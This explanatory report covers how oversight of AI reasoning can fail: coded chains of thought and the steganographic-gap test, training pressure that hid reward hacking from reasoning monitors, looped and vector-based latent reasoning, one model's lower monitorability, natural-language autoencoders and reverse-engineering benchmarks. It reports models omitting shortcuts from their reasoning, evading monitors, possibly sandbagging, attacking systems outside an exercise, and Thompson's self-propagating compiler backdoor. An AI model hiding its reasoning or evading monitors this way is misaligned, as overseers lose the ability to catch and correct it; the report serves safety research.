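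Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a small model to paraphrase coded reasoning. They rewarded it for rewrites that helped the sentinel nearly as much as the receiver without changing the receiver's answers. The gap almost disappeared. Training a paraphraser without this reward did not have this effect, so rewording alone had not made the content accessible to the sentinel.

### What the auditor must already have

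The auditor, the person or system running this test, must be able to intercept the text, show it to both readers separately, and observe their decisions in a setting, such as a sandbox, where a wrong or malicious decision does no harm. A developer can usually do this with written reasoning, but an outsider who sees only summaries cannot.

She also has to choose a task with known answers, and the gap is informative only if she chooses well. If the hidden message concerns a backdoor but she tests whether readers can solve the programming problem, she may find no gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks, each built around a specific danger. Even then, the test can miss a message whose effects appear only after the test has ended.

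The sentinel must be trustworthy and about as capable as the receiver, and it must not know the code. Both readers also have to perform as well as they can. If the sentinel underperforms, the auditor may report encoding where there is none, and if the receiver underperforms, she may miss encoding that is there. A receiver that knew about the test could underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than on an ordinary test, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose identity the auditor can keep secret.

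In these experiments, the researchers either enciphered the text themselves or trained models to use a code, because current models have only rudimentary abilities to use codes on their own. The results show that the measure responds to known codes, but they do not show how common such codes are.

### Readable reasoning that leaves out what the model did

A chain of thought can also be written entirely in clear English and fail to mention what mattered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. Developers often penalise reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning.

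The training run was small and produced no released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

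Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, it would take 126 by the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. The unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had made the model mention them less often.

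None of the remedies for unreadable text would have helped here. A grader would have found the reasoning legible, and there would have been nothing to translate with a dictionary. If the text contained no trace of the shortcut, the steganographic gap would be about zero, because the receiver could not find the shortcut there either.

OpenAI has a similar problem with o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, 54.9% of samples from near the end of capabilities training contained metagaming, compared with 2.7% from the released version. The rate of misbehavior also fell, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing its metagaming down, and OpenAI is still working on how to tell which.

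A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can more easily leave things out. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Google could count the shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning because the solutions showed signs of them. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen mentions of hacking fall by 61% and might well have reported that the model was improving.

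## Reasoning that leaves no text

Google's model left some shortcuts out of its written reasoning. A model can also reach an answer without writing out any steps, and some recent designs let models do much more of their reasoning this way.

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model recalculates these numbers and passes them to the next, and after the last layer the model writes one token. Suppose a county's emergency office asks a model when the gas can be turned back on. The river stands at 9 metres and falls half a metre a day. Crews can't enter until it reaches 6 metres, and they then need two days to inspect the pipes. The model might write "3 metres to fall, so 6 days, plus 2 makes 8", and a monitor could check each step. Or it might do the sums inside its layers and write only "8", which would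 leave the monitor no written steps to check.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so on longer problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out.

### One loop, step by step

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, gets more steps out of the same layers by running some of them repeatedly before it writes a token. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, has two input layers ($P$), a block of four layers that repeats ($R$) and two output layers ($C$). For a text $x$ and $r$ loops,

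$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Here $e$ is the text in vector form, $s_i$ is the working state after $i$ loops, and $p$ gives the probability of each possible next token. The state starts as random numbers, and every loop receives both the text and the previous state. With three loops, the gas question might go like this:

| Step | Inside the model | What a monitor of the text sees |
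|---|---|---|
| Input layers | The question becomes vectors | The question |
| First loop | The state comes to encode a fall of 3 metres | Nothing new |
| Second loop | The same layers run on that state, which now encodes 6 days | Nothing new |
| Third loop | The layers run again, and the state encodes day 8 | Nothing new |
| Output layers | The state becomes a token | "8" |
| Next token | The model adds "8" to the text and starts again from the input layers | The text so far |

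Real loops may not divide a calculation this neatly, but the right-hand column would be the same however they divided it. A developer could record the state after each loop, but the record would contain only lists of numbers.

With 32 loops, Huginn applies 132 layers to each token (2 + 4 × 32 + 2) but stores the weights of only eight. This saves memory and may also save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computation. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a less favourable summary of the research, written by an AI model. According to that summary, a larger model has usually beaten a more heavily looped one given the same computation, though the developers of Loopie, the largest published looped model,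 say they have overcome this disadvantage with two loops.

Kahn also describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped model, which is true only if the model goes straight to its answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as having more layers does. The model can still write a long chain of thought, though it may not need to write as much.

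### Vectors in place of words

Other designs skip the words between steps. In Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, the vector that would normally select the next word becomes the next input instead. The model can repeat this for as many steps as the developer allows before it writes anything.

A milder version, Soft Thinking, feeds back a blend of word vectors, such as 70% "six" and 30% "five". Turing Post, an AI newsletter, notes that software can turn such a blend back into text, but that there is no comparable way to convert Coconut's hidden vectors. How much of the reasoning a monitor can read therefore depends on the design.

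Google DeepMind researchers proposed measuring this loss by "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without passing through something readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a formula. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 17\big)$$

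The logarithms appear because adding up $d$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 d$ rounds. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations per layer, or 5,160 in all. The same model can have very different depths depending on how a developer runs it:

| How the 60 layers run | Layers between written tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
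| Once | 60 | 5,160 |
| Looped twice | 120 | 10,320 |
| Looped 32 times | 1,920 | 165,120 |
| Coconut-style, 1,000 passes before a word | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

Looping 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once, so a looped model isn't necessarily more opaque than an ordinary one. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000.

The measure describes how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning, but not how well the model uses it or whether its text is legible. There is also no agreed safe level. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this. In remarks quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he reports their view that a limit on depth means little unless it is very low, and he calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound".

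### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

In September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers from this that Astra uses three or four loops, but this is a guess because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention recurrent depth, and the monitoring section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers only to "architectural changes".

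OpenAI reports there that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer. The score is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

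The size of the fall depends on how much the model writes. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored below Sol at most lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. On two tests the gap remained even in long reasoning. In one, which used health questions, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds in its reasoning looked independent of that information. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

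The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much Astra could do without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on competition maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. One question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI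 had published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It asked the model to secretly solve maths problems while doing a programming job, choosing problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the hidden work. The monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the release, adds that written reasoning can help a wrongdoer without giving anything away, as when somebody plotting a revolution keeps the train timetable in a notebook that the secret police read.

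In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, especially those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose.

### Better behaviour, judged partly by the reasoning

Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
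| Tried to get around a warning or blocked access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard security problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first row is the least reliable, because the monitor that raised the flags evaluated the model's chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that a model could collect fewer flags by writing less about what it is doing, without behaving any better. This objection is much weaker for the third row, because an attack on a server shows up in the model's actions.

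Astra may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. It wrote that it might be in one in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had written this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But that comparison still includes any tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

Outside testers at the AI Security Institute saw worse behaviour in simulated security challenges that Astra had failed before. Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the exercise. The institute counted such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it.

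OpenAI has revised the system card several times. On 9 September it added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also clarified that it can measure reasoning about graders and monitors only where the model writes it down. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which do not affect the results above, and updated some of the alignment tests. The table shows the original results, and an appendix gives results for the updated tests and information on two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

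### Whether the loops are to blame

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and has risen with the ability to work without writing across several generations of models. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, claimed more broadly that the whole fall in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct pressure on the text.

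*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes. Models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could handle without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six, while the AI Security Institute's figures for Sol and Astra differ by a factor of 8.6. This rough calculation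 is a reason not to rule out depth as a significant factor, even if Astra is only twice as deep as Sol. It is weak evidence, because the researchers were not confident in the 1.3 figure, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues from the trend instead. Based on Astra's general ability, its author would have expected a result between five and nine minutes on the institute's measure, so something else must account for the rest. It adds that OpenAI's explanation, that intelligence itself reduces monitorability, would be worse news, because each stronger model would then be harder to monitor than the last, whereas a developer can undo a design choice.

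Other critics worry more about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops and OpenAI had set it low for now. Huginn's number of loops can be raised in this way. Its developers trained it with an average of 32 loops and could run it with 64. But the largest published looped models use only two to four loops, and some become unstable with more.

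Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". He said that after OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Some critics softened after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, called it "great news" that the increase in depth was small, but urged companies to go no further.

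Several OpenAI researchers, including Korbak and Jasmine Wang, have called for leading developers to commit jointly to not building models that reason mainly in vectors. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the card gives no figure for the limit.

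According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might get models to write more of their reasoning or add "activation monitoring", which examines the vectors inside the network. A simple activation monitor only raises an alarm, so an overseer who wants to know what a vector is about also needs a way to put it into words.

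### Matching a vector to a sentence

Researchers encountered this problem years before Astra, in small networks trained to cooperate by sending each other vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein named these messages "neuralese" in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). In one of their games, two cars have to pass each other safely, but neither driver can see the other car. Networks played the game by exchanging vectors and people by exchanging words.

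No vector came with an English translation. Andreas and colleagues decided that a vector and a sentence mean the same thing if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the world. They could estimate those beliefs from records of the games, which showed where a network's car was when it sent a given vector and where people's cars were when they used a given sentence. Let $b_z$ be the listener's beliefs after the vector $z$, and $b_w$ the beliefs after the sentence $w$. The translation is the sentence with the smallest average KL divergence between the two:

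$$\mathrm{tr}(z) = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_z\,\|\,b_w)\big]$$

Suppose a vector leaves a listener 90% sure that the other car is to the north. "I'm up north" would leave her 80% sure, and "go ahead" 30% sure. These beliefs diverge from the one the vector produces by about 0.05 bits and 1.15 bits, so the method translates the vector as "I'm up north". Players who communicated through these translations did nearly as well as players who shared a language.

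The method catches a consistent swap of left and right, which no conversation would reveal, because the records show where each car was. But it requires that people have talked about the same situations, and it tests translations only against the facts that the researchers chose to record. If the vector also encoded something about the driver's plans, the translation could omit it and still match perfectly. Nobody has a comparable list of situations for a language model's unwritten reasoning about a proof or a program.

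Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried translation without such records in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. Their agents invented codes of discrete symbols while playing games in which one agent had to tell another which picture it had seen. The researchers then trained a translator on these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no message matched to a caption.

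They tested the translations with a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The translations scored 0.19, less than a third of the way from random text (0.15) to human-written captions (0.29). The translator evidently recovered something from the codes, but an overseer who read only the translation would often get the wrong idea of the picture.

### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

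In 2026, Anthropic researchers and the independent researcher Slava Chalnev separately developed natural-language autoencoders, which produce a description of any vector from inside a language model. The central difficulty, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, is that nobody knows what a given vector encodes, so nobody can mark a description as right or wrong. The researchers instead test whether a second network can rebuild the vector from the description alone.

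Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives a vector $h$ from a layer about two thirds of the way up and writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the rebuilder, reads them and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The score compares that distance with the result of always guessing the average vector $\bar h$:

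$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things the model never writes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate method of tracing the network's calculations supported this.

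### Whether the words mean what they seem to

A high score shows that the description contains information the rebuilder can use, but an overseer may not be able to get the same information from it. Because the two networks train together, they could invent a private code, as the picture-game agents did, and score perfectly with text that seemed to describe something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not prevent this. They discourage it by first training both networks on ordinary summaries of text, and by penalising the describer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

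Because of this risk, Redwood Research excludes such text from its definition of readable output. If a model reasoned by passing itself strongly optimised descriptions of its vectors, Redwood would calculate its opaque serial depth as if it had written nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before the rebuilder read them. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but those changes also remove information. The results make it unlikely that much of the content depends on exact wording or order. However, these tests would not expose a consistent swap of meanings. If the networks used "left" to mean right, the French translation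 would use *gauche*, and the rebuilder might well interpret that as right too.

A better way to test such a swap is to edit the description and see how the model's output changes. In one experiment, researchers asked the model for an odd number, but a hidden instruction said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the rebuilder turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model gave odd numbers much more often, as one would expect if the words had the same meaning in the network as they do for a reader. In a similar experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

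The descriptions are in plain English, but they also often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training while the rebuilding score rose, so a better score did not make individual claims more trustworthy. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims made the rebuilding worse than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

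Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could count these errors because they had the text. Claims about what a model suspects or intends are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate study of the method, does not call even outlandish descriptions false, because nobody can rule out that they reflect the underlying computation.

The researchers faced this difficulty with a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers couldn't confirm that the model suspected this, so they checked whether signs of suspicion varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the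 researchers made a scenario more realistic. This held even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions produced false alarms, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from the descriptions and testing them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They found such examples, which they could read without the autoencoder.

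## Compiled programs and code too dense to review

Processor makers publish documentation of what every machine code instruction does, while the vectors inside a language model have no equivalent. Most programmers still cannot review a compiled program, and there is some source code they cannot review even when they know the language well.

### What compiling removes

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine code that a processor can run. Suppose the county's emergency office has a program that works out when the gas can come back on, allowing two days for each metre the river has to fall and two more for the inspection. One function does the calculation:

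```c
int days_until_gas_on(int river_m, int safe_m) {
    return 2 * (river_m - safe_m) + 2;  /* 2 days a metre, then inspection */
}
```

With the river at 9 metres and a safe level of 6, it returns 8. A compiler for an ordinary PC can turn the function into seven bytes, shown here on the left, with the usual abbreviations for the instructions on the right:

```
29 f7          sub  edi, esi
8d 44 3f 02    lea  eax, [rdi+rdi+2]
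c3             ret
```

The first instruction subtracts the safe level from the river's level. The second doubles the result and adds 2, and the third returns the answer. A disassembler produces the right-hand column by looking up the bytes. A decompiler goes further and tries to reconstruct source code. Ghidra, a free one created by the US National Security Agency, would produce something like this:

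```c
int FUN_00101130(int param_1, int param_2) {
    return (param_1 - param_2) * 2 + 2;
}
```

The arithmetic is correct, but the comment and the original names are gone. The new names come from the function's position in the file and the order of its inputs. Even the type `int` is partly a guess, because the compiler would have produced the same bytes if the programmer had declared that the numbers could never be negative.

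No reader could tell from these seven bytes alone that the function concerns a river. A restaurant's program for counting the seats left after some tables break could compile to exactly the same bytes, if the tables are square and pushed together in a row, with two people at each table plus one at either end. A Burmese notice can contain everything that its English translation does, but compiling discards information, and by Shannon's measure no later processing can restore it. In a full program, other clues, such as on-screen messages, may suggest that the function concerns a river.

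The bytes completely define what the program does, but a reviewer also needs to know whether that is what the office wanted. Suppose a fault changes the byte 02 to fe, which stands for −2. The function now returns 4, two days before the river is low enough for crews to enter. The decompiler would correctly show that the function subtracts 2 instead of adding it, but a reviewer who did not know about the inspection would have no reason to object. An AI assistant might help by suggesting names, but it could give the faulty function the same reassuring name as the correct one.

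Real binaries are much harder to follow. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* that compilers also merge functions into one another, write loops out as repeated blocks and reorder instructions to make the program faster. In their example, the decompiled code of a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, is full of names like `bVar49` and `local_148`. The one useful name that survives is `system`, a function the code calls at the end to run a piece of text as a command. Its name survives because the function belongs to a shared library, so the program has to request it by name.

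### Why reading the source is not enough

A reviewer who has the source code might read it and ignore the binary. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained why this can fail. The C compiler is written in C, so an existing compiler binary has to compile each new version, and that binary can pass on things that no longer appear in the source.

Thompson began with a harmless example. To make the compiler accept a new symbol for the vertical tab character, he wrote the character's number, 11, into its source and compiled it. He could then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol, because the compiled binary already translated the symbol to 11.

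He used the same method for an attack. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled the login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Compiling the clean source with the rigged compiler would still produce a rigged compiler, which would produce a rigged login program.

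Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code. Reading the binary might not help either. Schneier reports in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) that Thompson tried the attack on an experimental victim, who disassembled the binaries and still noticed nothing because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

One check is to have several people compile the same source independently and compare the results. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. If a distributor has added something to its binary that is not in the source, its copy will differ from the others. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Debian, a widely used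 version of Linux, has since 9 May 2026 blocked packages that fail this test from the branch that becomes its next release. According to Reproducible Builds, 95.2% of the packages for that release were reproducible on ordinary PC processors.

Reproducible builds do not stop Thompson's attack if everybody uses the same rigged compiler, because they will all get the same rigged binary. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that brings in a second compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s$ its source code and $T$ the second compiler. Write $c(s,T)$ for the binary that $T$ produces from $s$. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the test is

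$$X_1 = c(s,T), \qquad X_2 = c(s,X_1), \qquad \text{and then check whether } X_2 = A$$

The bytes of $X_1$ will usually differ from those of $A$, because $T$ generates different instructions. But $X_1$ should behave as the source $s$ specifies, and so should $A$ if it has not been rigged. The two should then produce identical output when they compile the same source. An unrigged $A$ compiles $s$ into a copy of itself, so $X_2$ should match $A$ exactly. A rigged $A$ contains extra instructions that $X_2$ lacks.

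The test requires the suspect compiler to always produce the same output from the same input. The second compiler must be able to compile $s$ and must not contain a trick that affects this test, but it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to rig every compiler the defender might choose, and the defender can choose after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one he had corrupted on purpose.

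A compiler that passes Wheeler's test may still do something its users would object to. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs to report on how they ran. The test would not typically detect such code. Wheeler claims only that if a compiler passes, a reviewer can learn what it does by reading its source instead of its binary.

Neither reply helps an overseer who doesn't have the source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that do not release their source code.

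### How well AI systems read binaries

An overseer who has only a program's binary can ask an AI system what the program does. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on small puzzle programs that accept only the right password, file or key. The models had disassemblers, Ghidra and debuggers, with five minutes and three submissions for each puzzle. On 12 puzzles written for the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. They did worse on eight public puzzles, solving three, two and one respectively. No model solved a puzzle after its first submission failed. In some runs, the model found the code that checked the password but timed out because it kept exploring instead of submitting an answer.

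The 12 new puzzles had only 17 to 54 lines of source code each. Spence and colleagues built a much harder test, SRE-Bench, from 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing the benchmark from scratch, including the programs, and kept it private so that no model could have trained on it. The programs include games, file compressors, network software, device firmware and imitation malware. The researchers compiled these programs in different ways into 262 binaries, about half with added protection against analysis, and set six tasks for each. For a file compressor, for example, a model has to work out the file format well enough to decode archives exactly.

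| Model | Binaries graded | Average tasks solved, out of six | Solved all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% |

Astra has the fewest graded binaries because it often refused the work on security grounds. Its high score does not depend on which binaries it refused. In a separate test on all 262 binaries, without the safeguards that led to those refusals or a spending limit, it solved all six tasks in 88.0% of attempts.

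GPT-5.5 did well on the small puzzles but fully solved fewer than one in 25 of these binaries. The two tests differ in many ways, so Spence and colleagues also compared three compression programs, each compiled in the same eight ways. GPT-5.5 fully solved all eight versions of a private program of about 1,100 lines and all eight of a lightly modified copy of gzip, a well-known public program. It fully solved only three of the eight versions of a full-sized private program. Size and unfamiliarity together made the task hard, presumably because a model that recognises a program has much less to work out.

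The names that compilers can leave in a binary helped the weaker models in a similar way. When the researchers stripped these names, the four weakest models lost 50 to 71% of their score. Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10 to 15%, and Astra lost nothing.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) investigated where models get stuck by testing nine models, all older than Astra, on 88 puzzles from security competitions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with the standard instructions, at 62%. On the harder puzzles, models understood the program's branching logic in 54% of both successful and failed runs, but they recognised the main algorithm in 76% of successful runs and only 46% of failed ones.

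The researchers then applied a form of the remedy test by letting the models work for longer. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 a puzzle turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes, and other ways of extending the runs did the same for 10 to 15% of failures. Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The failures therefore seem to have come more from a lack of skill than from a lack of time.

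Some of the successes did not require reading the binary. Opus 4.7 gave the exact answer to two of the 27 easier puzzles from their descriptions alone. After the researchers renamed the harder puzzles, GPT-5 solved only 70% of those it had solved under their original names. Part of that drop may be chance, because the study ran each combination of model, instructions and puzzle only once, and a model can fail a puzzle on a second attempt even if the name hasn't changed.

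Even a very capable model can give conflicting answers about the same binary. In the test without safeguards, Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 binaries. It fully solved 260 at least once, but it also failed at least once on 69 of those. The benchmark's private grader could identify the correct attempts, but an overseer who cannot read binaries would have no such grader. Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra could pick out its own correct attempts.

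### Looking for a fault that may not exist

Finding a backdoor in a binary is harder than finding the password to a puzzle program, because the overseer gets no confirmation of a correct answer and there may be no backdoor to find. Grabowski and colleagues tested this task by planting backdoors in open-source network programs and giving models the binaries without the source code. The models could use reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, and in most tasks they had to say where the malicious code began. The researchers chose backdoors that a skilled analyst could spot fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original test, finding 49% of the backdoors.

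In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server in five minutes. It searched the server's 26 shared libraries for functions that can run commands, which led it to a function called `li_check_debug_header`. The model said that a "debug header" function with this ability was a classic sign of a backdoor, and the decompiled code confirmed it. The function's name had survived in the library and strongly hinted at its purpose.

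Opus 4.6 failed on a simpler case. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network, so that it would run any command an attacker put in a certain kind of message. The model found the function responsible and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was dnsmasq's ordinary way of running scripts and never checked where the commands came from. Its explanation was plausible because dnsmasq does have a legitimate feature for running scripts.

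Models also reported backdoors or other problems in clean programs 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described how an attacker could run commands through one of a server's settings, but in the source code, the server treats that setting only as a number. On the later leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs. The whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, so zero false alarms on it does not show that they would be rare in practice.

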